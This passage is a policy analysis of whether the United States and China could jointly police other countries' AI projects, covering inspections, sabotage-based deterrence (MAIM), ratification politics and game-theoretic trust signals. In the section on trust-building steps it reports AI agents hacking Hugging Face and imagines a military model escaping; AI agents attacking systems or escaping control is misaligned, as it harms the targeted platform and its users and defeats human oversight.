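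The companies expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Until others do the same, an attacker who knows the flaws has an advantage, and a spy agency may also be able to read old messages it has recorded. Washington could reassure Beijing by telling it exactly which algorithms are weak, but that would help China attack everyone who had not yet switched, including Americans.

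### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Inspections could calm some of these suspicions, but they can also be threatening. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control usually fails because the inspections needed to verify a deal would also show the inspecting state how to attack or out-arm the other. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspector would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

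Suppose Washington would accept a freeze only if inspections had a 70% chance of catching a forbidden training run in China. Suppose also that any inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching one would reveal how to cripple Chinese data centres. Then no level of inspection would satisfy both governments, even if neither planned to cheat.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, two states could always make a deal, however much one of them wanted to cheat. They could add inspectors until cheating was not worth trying. That conclusion is probably too optimistic for AI, because inspectors could count every chip and still miss a researcher who found a more efficient way to train a model.

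Their clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. The United Nations sent inspectors to check that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons of mass destruction, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programs also protected Saddam, so interviews with its staff could have helped someone kill him. He obstructed inspections of that office and of his palaces. American officials mostly concluded that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

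If China kept Americans out of a military data centre, Washington might make the same mistake. China could be hiding a forbidden training run, or it could be protecting software that controls its missiles. The United States has secrets to protect in similar places. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve ordinary businesses.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit military aircraft. Battleships took years to build, and spies could count them. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so verifying limits on aircraft would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its use can change even faster than an aircraft factory's output. The draft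 agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, though they acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

Inspecting third parties would raise the same problem. Chinese inspectors at an American-run data centre in the Gulf could learn how similar centres in Virginia work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists see the vulnerability of data centres as useful. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Wildeford compares it to nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it. They would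 threaten to sabotage the project, first by covert or cyber means and, as a last resort, by physical attack. Knowing this, no country would try to race ahead.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that it isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress, so they might attack too late or attack a harmless project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that well-funded projects may become very hard to hack. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat and make every crisis much more dangerous.

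*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that the race to superintelligence would create these tensions even without MAIM. In its view, states would consider sabotage anyway, so they would do better to agree on ways to make the threat more stable. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't make a weak threat credible.

Joint policing would fit awkwardly with MAIM. If the two powers sabotaged a third country's project together, each would learn what the other could do to its own data centres. That might make their threats against each other more believable, but it would also give both a reason to strengthen their defences. Both would need good defences to stop criminals from stealing their models, but under MAIM a data centre that nobody can sabotage is a provocation.

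The threat might also help joint policing by letting each government punish a partner that cheated, so neither would have to rely entirely on trust. It would be easier to carry out against most third parties, which have fewer data centres and no nuclear weapons. But attacking a partner's client state could bring in the partner.

### Making the tools less threatening

The two governments could build some tools that work only if both consent. Britain and the United States did this with the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1958, which needed a key from each country to launch. A switch for disabling chips could require digital signatures from both Washington and Beijing, so that neither could use it against the other. But either government could delay the switch-off for days or refuse it to protect a client, and the one asking for it would have to share its evidence. The signatures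 would also have to be impossible to forge, which is harder to promise after the attack on HAWK and the December disclosure.

Warning each other before acting would require less. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, and the two countries could use the same line to give notice of planned action against a third party. In April 2017 the United States warned Russian forces in Syria before it fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase they were using. This reduced the risk of killing Russians and starting a bigger fight, but it also gave Russia a chance to warn Syria. An hour's notice of a strike on a data centre might be a good compromise, since nobody can move thousands of chips in an hour. But an hour's notice could ruin a cyber operation, because the target could disconnect its computers in minutes. Advance notice would weaken sanctions much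 less.

Inspectors can also use narrow technical tools that check one fact and reveal little else. In the early 1980s American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was access to a single production plant and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the arrangement would be enough.

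A similar device in a data centre could report only whether a group of chips was running a large training job. It would protect secrets better than a human inspector and could raise the alarm sooner. But engineers from both countries would first have to design it and convince themselves that it contained no hidden transmitter, which could take years. The device would also miss any kind of cheating that its designers had not thought of.

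A neutral organisation could run the inspections or hold the off switch. It would need time to hire experts and get permission to enter each site, and its staff would see secrets from both sides. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gives China a good reason to doubt that such a body would stay neutral. The organisation could protect secrets by reporting only whether a site had broken the rules. But if it accused a Chinese client, Beijing would want to see the evidence before acting, and that evidence might be what it had promised to keep secret.

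## Could leaders in either country win support for it at home?

Even if engineers designed inspections that both governments trusted, an American president would still need senators, agencies and companies to cooperate. China's leader would need his security services, armed forces and ministries to carry out their part. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this kind of problem a two-level game. A leader negotiates with a foreign government and with people at home, and both must accept the deal.

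A country's win-set, as Putnam uses the term, is the set of deals its domestic audience would accept. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the Senate would accept joint enforcement only if the United States kept its chip controls on China, while China's leaders would accept it only if the United States lifted them. The win-sets would then not overlap, even if Trump and Xi agreed on everything else.

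Putnam counts as approval any decision needed at home to carry out a deal, whether it is made by a formal vote or by agencies, interest groups or generals. If one of these groups refuses, a leader may break a promise he meant to keep, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. To the other country this can look just like cheating, and a leader who is deliberately cheating can blame his legislature.

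Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate their troubles at home, because a negotiator with little room to give way can drive a harder bargain. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

### Who could block it in Washington?

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US senators present, or 67 if all 100 take part. If one party held 55 seats and all 55 voted yes, the president would still need 12 senators from the other party. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with only 48 senators voting for it.

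Opinion on China doesn't divide neatly by party. In May 2026 Semafor asked three senators about the planned AI talks. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, expected theft of intellectual property and said, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner." The senators were discussing only talks, which would require much less of the United States than a freeze would.

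The president could avoid the two-thirds vote by asking for ordinary majorities in both houses, as Nixon did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. He could also sign an agreement on his own authority. But a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would argue over whether the law covers a freeze on military AI.

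Congress can also block cooperation by withholding money. Since 2011 a clause in its spending laws, the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China without specific permission. The science office met Chinese officials in May 2011 despite the ban. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not control the president's diplomacy in this way, but Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law. Congress was still renewing the clause ten years after Frank Wolf, the congressman behind it, retired in January 2015.

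A clause like the Wolf Amendment could stop the Commerce Department from paying inspectors to work with Chinese colleagues. But the amendment allows work that NASA certifies will not leak sensitive technology, and NASA has used this exception to coordinate observations of a Chinese moon landing. Narrow technical exchanges might therefore survive even if Congress is hostile.

The House Select Committee that investigated China's fentanyl exports can't write laws, but it can hold hearings and publicise every sign of Chinese cheating. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, so suspicion of China was common in both parties. Agencies could obstruct joint policing less publicly. Intelligence officers might refuse to share what they know about a third party's data centre, and the Pentagon might refuse to let Chinese inspectors near its cloud providers.

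Congress may also limit what a president can offer China. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill and were seeking Trump's approval to proceed. If those controls became law, Trump could not lift them as part of a deal with China without returning to Congress.

AI companies have reasons both to support and to oppose a deal. A freeze would hurt companies that have promised investors rapid growth, but joint enforcement would also hold back their foreign competitors. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Amodei of Anthropic wants to keep the export controls. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. A deal that compensated China with chips might therefore win Nvidia's support and lose Anthropic's.

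The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections makes this harder to predict. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the thaw with China. Democratic voters are more open to cooperation than Republican voters, but Democratic politicians may still want to attack Trump for being soft on Beijing before the 2028 presidential election.

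### What Americans tell pollsters

It is hard to find a recent poll on whether Americans would support joining China to police other countries' AI projects. The closest is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Respondents weakly agreed that the two countries should cooperate to avoid an AI arms race. They also weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

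Newer polls cover parts of the question. Three asked about safety rules that might slow the United States down: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and a Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Kafura's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (2026) covers relations with China in general, and Montanaro's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) covers trade in sensitive technology. The University of Maryland asked about a treaty with an enforcement agency, and America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked about trust.

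| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if the United States may lose its lead? | Majority in favour |
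| Politico, in Goddard | September 2026 | Acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |
| Chicago Council, in Kafura | 10–21 July 2026 | Friendly cooperation with China, or limiting its power? | 57% cooperation, 40% limiting |
| NPR, Chicago Council and Ipsos, in Montanaro | May 2026 | Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products to China? | About 70% in favour |
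| University of Maryland | After 2024 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it? | 74% in favour |
| America's New Majority Project | Undated | Trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI? | 74% do not |

Most Americans seem willing to accept strict rules for AI, and even an international body to enforce some of them, but they don't expect China to keep its word. A president would probably do better to present joint enforcement as a system of inspections than as a partnership. Poll answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents overwhelmingly supported safety standards when the trade-off was slower development, but they were divided in the Politico poll when the trade-off was the risk of falling behind.

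*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Asked how concerned they would be "if China was the world leader in AI development and use", 72% chose six or more on a ten-point scale. Yet multinational and public-private partnerships were more popular than the US government when respondents were asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common single answer, though, was "none of the above", and people who chose a multinational partnership may have been picturing Britain and Japan rather than China.

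*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 55% supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% opposed it. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls against adversaries, so an agreement that relaxed those controls would have to overcome opposition in both parties.

### Who could block it in Beijing?

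A US president needs 67 senators to approve a treaty. China's legislature also formally approves treaties, but it is very unlikely to reject one that the party leadership wants. Xi can also remove people who stand in his way. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general.

But Xi would still depend on many organisations to carry out a deal. The armed forces would have to open some data centres to inspectors, and the state security ministry, whose head has called American models a threat, would have to share intelligence with the Americans. Huawei sells more chips in China because of American export controls, so a deal that let Nvidia sell its best chips there again would hurt Huawei. Local officials want investment and may protect the companies that bring it. In 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into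 air-quality monitors to lower the pollution readings. Officials with a valuable AI company in their district could also try to deceive inspectors.

Policing other countries would also go against China's stated principles. Since a 1954 agreement with India, China has held that states should not interfere in one another's internal affairs, and it regularly condemns sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows sanctions, and even force, without UN approval, which Chinese leaders would find very hard to defend in public.

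China has made exceptions to its doctrine of non-interference. It voted for UN sanctions on North Korea after each of the country's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also put heavy economic pressure on South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system, without officially admitting it. So the doctrine would probably not prevent China from quietly refusing to supply chips, and a Security Council resolution could make open sanctions acceptable. But Russia, France and Britain can also veto resolutions, so France could block one aimed at Mistral and Russia could block one aimed at its own military program.

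China would also risk its standing among developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping those countries build up their AI. If China then joined the United States in closing developing countries' data centres, their governments could accuse it of running a cartel. China needs their votes on other matters, such as resisting criticism of its treatment of the Uyghurs. It would find a freeze easier to explain to them if the freeze visibly stopped American and Chinese companies too.

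Chinese Communist Party leaders debate in secret, so outsiders know very little about how they would argue over policing AI projects jointly with the United States. The Chinese scholars who meet foreigners may not know what the security services think. The evidence on Chinese domestic politics is therefore much weaker than the evidence on the US Senate, and the lack of public opposition in China is a poor guide to how much opposition exists in private.

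### Could a hawk do it, or could they do it quietly?

Nixon had built his career on fighting communism, so few Americans could accuse him of being naive when he went to Beijing in 1972. If even a hawk supports a deal, doubters may conclude it is safe. By this argument, Trump, who started a trade war with China, could win support for joint enforcement more easily than a president known for wanting good relations.

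The comparison has some weaknesses. Nixon's visit needed no vote in Congress and put no limits on American companies. Trump may also be losing his reputation as a hawk, and without it his support for a deal won't reassure other hawks. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* notes that he has softened his language on China considerably in his second term. Yet Kafura finds that 63% of Republicans in his "Make America Great Again" movement would rather limit China's power.

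A dovish president might also win support for a deal. *The Ratification Premium* argues that doves can overcome their reputations by striking bargains with other politicians. In 2010 President Barack Obama won Senate approval for a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, after promising about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. A president seeking an AI treaty might have to offer tighter chip controls or more money for military AI. Either could win over senators but make the deal unacceptable to Beijing.

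The two governments could instead avoid ratification by acting in parallel. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts about a week later. Neither waited for a treaty. Washington and Beijing could similarly use their existing export laws to deny chips to the same suspicious project, and neither would have to mention the other.

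Quiet executive action could work well for warnings and for refusing to sell chips, but badly for a freeze on American companies, which could sue over an order that no law authorized. The Supreme Court has already struck down tariffs that Trump imposed over fentanyl. Secret cooperation could also fail if it became public. Putnam recalls that the Reagan administration's talks with Iran on trading arms for hostages collapsed as soon as they were exposed, although both governments seemed to want the deal. If someone leaked that China was helping the United States shut down a project in a developing country, Beijing would look worse than if it had announced the policy.

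### What happens when the president changes?

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president might abandon any agreement he makes. China saw this happen with the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program, to which it was a party. Obama never submitted that deal to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in 2018, even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. American climate policy has also swung back and forth with changes of president.

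The fear of a reversal makes a deal less valuable from the start. Suppose China loses 10 at once by joining, because it has to cut off a client and open its data centres, and then gains 2 a year. Over eight years the deal is worth 16 − 10 = 6. But suppose a new American president takes office after two years and withdraws from the deal with probability *p*. China then expects 4 + 12(1 − *p*) − 10, or 6 − 12*p*, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above 50%. If China would lose another 6 in a collapse, because American companies can restart training faster, the expected value falls to 6 − 18*p* and China should refuse above about 33%.

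A government that joined anyway might sincerely prefer to cooperate but still keep a secret project going, because it doubted that its partner's next government would cooperate.

Senate ratification would help a deal last, though a later president might still leave it. President George W. Bush left a missile-defence treaty with Moscow in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2. But winning 67 votes would show that the deal had support in both parties, and leaving might then do a new president more political harm. China would also be less exposed to a US withdrawal if it gave and received something each year than if it gave up a lot at the start.

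Americans also have reason to worry about whether China's commitment would last. Xi is 73, has no term limit and has named no successor. He may outlast several American presidents, but nobody knows what the next Chinese leader would do. Xi could also reverse course himself without asking a legislature, the way China suspended drug cooperation three days after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Some promises survive because people at home want them kept. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before he did, so he could have taken the benefit and broken his promise. He kept it, although Congress had resisted and his closest political aides opposed it. Putnam credits a powerful minority inside each government that already favoured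 the policy and used the foreign promise to win the argument. A president who wanted an AI deal to last would need similar allies in the Treasury, the Pentagon and Congress, and some of them would have to stay in office after he left.

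## How much trust is needed, and which actions could build it?

A government that joins its rival in policing other countries' AI projects takes several risks. The rival might hide a project abroad, go easy on its client states, or elect a president who abandons the deal. The government can't rule all of this out, so it has to decide how much confidence in its rival it needs before agreeing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed this kind of decision as a game between two states, which gives a way to calculate that level of confidence.

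### The trust threshold

Each state chooses to enforce the limits or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because two trustworthy states would both enforce if each were sure the other would too. The table gives made-up values for a trustworthy state.

| | Partner enforces | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State enforces | R = 4 | S = −6 |
| State cheats | T = 3 | P = 0 |

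A state that cheats while its partner enforces does slightly worse than if both had enforced, perhaps because some dangerous projects survive. A state does worst when it enforces alone, because it has cut off its clients and held back its own labs while its rival has done neither.

Let *p* be the chance that the partner is trustworthy and will actually enforce. Enforcing is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, and cheating is worth 3*p*. So the state should enforce if 10*p* − 6 is at least 3*p*, which means *p* must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. The general formula for this trust threshold is:

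threshold = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The state loses P − S, here 6, if it enforces and its partner cheats. It gains R − T, here 1, if it enforces and its partner also enforces. Since the possible loss is six times the possible gain, the state needs odds of at least six to one that its partner will enforce.

Less ambitious cooperation needs less trust. If a state lost only 0.5 by relying on a dishonest incident alert, and R − T stayed at 1, the threshold would be 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If it lost 2 by refusing to sell chips while its partner kept selling them, the threshold would be 0.67.

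Good intentions alone are not enough to meet the threshold. Suppose Beijing is 95% sure that the American president sincerely wants to cooperate, but sees only a 90% chance that Congress and the agencies will let him. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is just too low. Fear can also push *p* below the threshold. If Washington thinks Beijing is trustworthy but too suspicious to take part, Washington should stay out too, and two governments that both wanted to cooperate would end up cheating.

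### What makes a signal convincing

A trustworthy state can try to raise its partner's trust with a costly signal. This is an action that, even if it won the partner's trust, would leave an exploiter worse off but a trustworthy state better off.

Suppose an exploiter has the same values as a trustworthy state, except that it values cheating a faithful partner at 4 and cooperating with one at 3. Winning the partner's trust is worth 4 to either kind of state, compared with a world where nobody enforces. Both would give a speech to win that trust, because they would lose almost nothing by it. Wasting money doesn't distinguish them either, because an exploiter would spend any sum that a trustworthy state would. To build trust, a step has to hurt the exploiter more. A trustworthy state might lose 1, in secrets, by opening its data centres to inspectors, but an exploiter might lose 7, because the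 inspectors would find its forbidden project.

Kydd found a difference of this kind in cooperation itself. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that both kinds of state lose equally when a partner cheats them, but only an exploiter gives up something it wanted by not cheating. A trustworthy state is therefore always a little more willing to risk cooperating. Kydd's full model has two rounds, and the first is a trial. If too little is at stake in the trial, exploiters will cooperate and wait until the second round to cheat, but if too much is at stake, trustworthy states won't risk taking part.

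The values above show how wide the useful range is. Let *t* be each side's starting trust and *s* the size of the trial relative to the full partnership.

- A trustworthy state that cooperates in the trial expects *t*(4*s* + 4) − 6*s*(1 − *t*), because a trustworthy partner will go on to the full partnership with it. If it cheats in the trial, it expects 3*st*. It will cooperate if *s* is at most 4*t*/(6 − 7*t*).
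- An exploiter that pretends to be trustworthy expects *t*(3*s* + 4) − 6*s*(1 − *t*). If it cheats straight away, it expects 4*st*. It won't bother to pretend if *s* is at least 4*t*/(6 − 5*t*).

With trust at 50%, a trial between 57% and 80% of the full size would separate the two kinds of state. With trust at 20%, the trial would have to be between 16% and about 17%. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however suspicious they are. That is true in the model, but no diplomat could size a step to fit a range about one percentage point wide.

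Real signals are also noisier than this. Suppose 90% of trustworthy states would take some step and 20% of exploiters would too. A government whose trust starts at 0.5 and sees its partner take the step should raise its trust to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, which is just short of 0.86. If the partner doesn't take the step, trust should fall to about 0.11.

| Trust at the start | After one such step | After two independent steps |
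|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 69% |
| 30% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the two steps are independent tests. But an exploiter that has already bluffed once may be quite willing to bluff again. If 80% of the exploiters that took the first step would also take the second, two steps would raise trust from 50% to only about 84%.

### Osgood's small steps and Gorbachev's large ones

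In 1962, long before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for building trust in stages, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory move, then makes it without waiting for a deal. The moves grow if the other side responds in kind, according to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*. Osgood wanted the moves to vary in type and the country making them to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

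Osgood had tried the idea out on a Harvard student group the year before. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told them that the arms race offered some hope, because both powers had learned from it to respond to each other's moves. He thought they could learn to respond to friendly moves the same way.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This helped with the partial test ban that the two powers and Britain signed that August, which restricted their own tests. But it did not get Soviet help against a third country. Khrushchev refused that summer to discuss China's nuclear program with Harriman.

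Osgood hoped that small moves would calm both sides, while Kydd cared about what a move reveals about the side making it. By Kydd's test, many of Osgood's opening moves would prove nothing, because a state that planned to exploit the other would make them too. They might still start an exchange that leads to moves requiring greater sacrifice.

Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. In a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. In 1988 he began withdrawing from Afghanistan, and that December he promised to cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and take several tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd argues that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have done these things, and that they eventually persuaded even very suspicious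 Americans that Gorbachev was not expansionist.

The Soviet economy was failing, so even a leader who still wanted to expand might have cut an army he could no longer afford. That would make the cuts weaker evidence of his intentions. But poverty doesn't explain the whole pattern, since an expansionist would probably have given up Eastern Europe last. Kydd did not offer the history as proof of his theory, and his model is flexible enough to fit many different outcomes.

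Gorbachev's most convincing steps involved client states, which is encouraging for joint enforcement. But he only stopped protecting those states, whereas joint enforcement would require the United States and China to act against their own clients.

### Is restraint worth the risk?

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has argued since the 1990s that the security dilemma can make restraint the safer choice even for a state that is unsure of its rival. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy rivals from insecure ones and applies the distinction to China and Russia. If they are greedy, the United States should deter them by strengthening its military advantages and weakening them economically. If they are insecure, the same policy could make things worse.

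Some of Glaser's argument applies to AI. American restraint could remove part of the reason for a race if Beijing wants advanced AI mainly because it fears American AI, but it would give Beijing time to catch up if its aim is to dominate others. The argument is strongest for steps that would do little harm if Washington misjudged Beijing's motives.

Evan Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state can usually reveal peaceful motives only by endangering itself. When defence has the advantage, even greedy states buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. He sees an exception only when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

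One of his cases is the troop cuts that Nikita Khrushchev announced in 1960, which would shrink the Soviet armed forces by about a third, or 1.2 million people. Khrushchev also said that missiles would make up for the lost soldiers, so Americans could easily see the cuts as modernisation. Closing some AI data centres would prove just as little if a country had already learned to train the same models with fewer chips.

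AI doesn't fit Montgomery's exception well, because cyber operations probably fail both of its conditions. Kydd would reply that a dangerous concession can be broken into smaller ones. That works only if each is still large enough that a state planning to exploit the other side wouldn't make it. When trust is low, there is very little room between a concession too small to meet that test and one too dangerous to make.

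Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random and secretly gave each one the payoffs of either a trustworthy player or an exploiter. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They played a trial round with stakes between 0.2 and 2 times those of the main round, then guessed which type their partner was.

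The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the main round when the trial had medium stakes. When the trial's stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When the stakes were highest, they made nearly 85% of those moves, but fewer players risked cooperating.

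Cooperation was disappointingly low, though. A trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for cheating a cooperator, $0.33 if both cheated and nothing for cooperating alone, so the trust threshold was only 0.5. Even when players knew that two thirds of partners were trustworthy, at most 54% of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the main round. When only one third were trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time with medium stakes. Many players were too pessimistic even after seeing their partner cooperate.

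Students playing for a dollar are a poor model for governments, which have advisers and intelligence services. But governments also have much more to lose and can't look up the odds that a partner is honest. If the true threshold for joint enforcement is near 0.86, they probably wouldn't do better than the students after a single trial.

### Which AI steps would pass the test?

The percentages in this table are guesses, but they show how much the details of a step matter. Each row starts from 50% trust.

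| Step | Trustworthy states that would take it | Exploiters that would take it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident that is already public | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Report a serious incident nobody else knows about | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Show visitors a data centre of the host's choice | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Open any data centre the visitors choose | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Shut down a valued client's project | 60% | 10% | 86% |
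| Ease chip controls (United States only) | 30% | 15% | 67% |

Reporting an incident is a good signal of trustworthiness only if the partner didn't already know about it. In July 2026, a group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). An American alert to Beijing after the news was out would have proved very little. An early warning that a secret military model had escaped would be far more convincing, because it would expose a weakness that China could exploit. But even that would mostly show that Washington is honest about its own projects, without showing that it would police an ally's.

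Opening a data centre to visitors has a similar limit, because an exploiter could show them a clean site and keep its forbidden project elsewhere. If visitors could choose any site at short notice, the exploiter would risk being caught, but even a trustworthy government might refuse because some of those buildings hold military secrets. An exploiter that had moved its project to a client state's territory could also open every site at home without exposing it.

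Acting against a client is the most relevant step because joint enforcement would require it. If Beijing shut down a valuable project in a friendly country after an American tip, it would give up money, influence and a possible hiding place. In the table, this raises trust from 50% to exactly the 6/7 threshold. However, an exploiter could sacrifice a minor client to protect a more useful one, so the client has to be important and the partner should choose it. A refusal would be less informative, since 40% of trustworthy states in the table also refuse. In the 1980s, for example, the United States sincerely opposed Pakistan's bomb but still protected Pakistan.

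A government's action against its own firm is harder to interpret, because the government may punish the firm over taxes, politics or local corruption and then present this as cooperation. When the United States prosecutes people for smuggling chips to China, Chinese officials learn that American agencies can enforce export rules, but not that they would do so for a shared purpose. An American order for a leading lab to stop work on an unreleased model would be much stronger evidence, as long as Chinese officials could check that the work had stopped.

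Easing chip controls would hurt an American government that planned to race ahead, because it would give away part of its main advantage. But a trustworthy government might fear the same loss, since it could not take the chips back if China cheated, which is Montgomery's problem again. Beijing might also suspect that the US was doing it for money. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China but demanded 25% of the revenue for the US government. Renting China monitored computing power for a few months at a time would be safer but would show less trust.

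China has a similar option with its rare earth controls. It suspended them for only one year, so it can soon take back most of what it gave up. A permanent change would be stronger evidence of its intentions.

### Is the incident channel a signal?

The September agreement to set up the incident channel was close to what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning statements that sincere and insincere speakers can make about equally easily. An exploiter would readily agree to a channel that didn't require it to report anything in particular.

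American officials also took care to limit the commitment. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese description of the deal quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls the technology AI.

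Talk that binds neither side can be useful when both want to avoid the same accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require "strategic mutual trust", only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. That fits the view that alerts need little trust. A phone call could stop one side from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, even if neither would trust the other to shut down a client's data centre.

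Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. Lim and Kok write that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine calls about small incidents could build that habit, and would also show each side what the other normally reports.

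The channel could start to give each government evidence of the other's trustworthiness if they agreed on what they must report. They have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, according to EconoTimes's description of Christopher LaRoche's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Neither government can therefore infer anything from the other's silence. If they agreed on criteria, a government that reported a serious incident promptly would earn some trust, and one that hid it would risk its partner finding out.

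### Chip curbs before a summit

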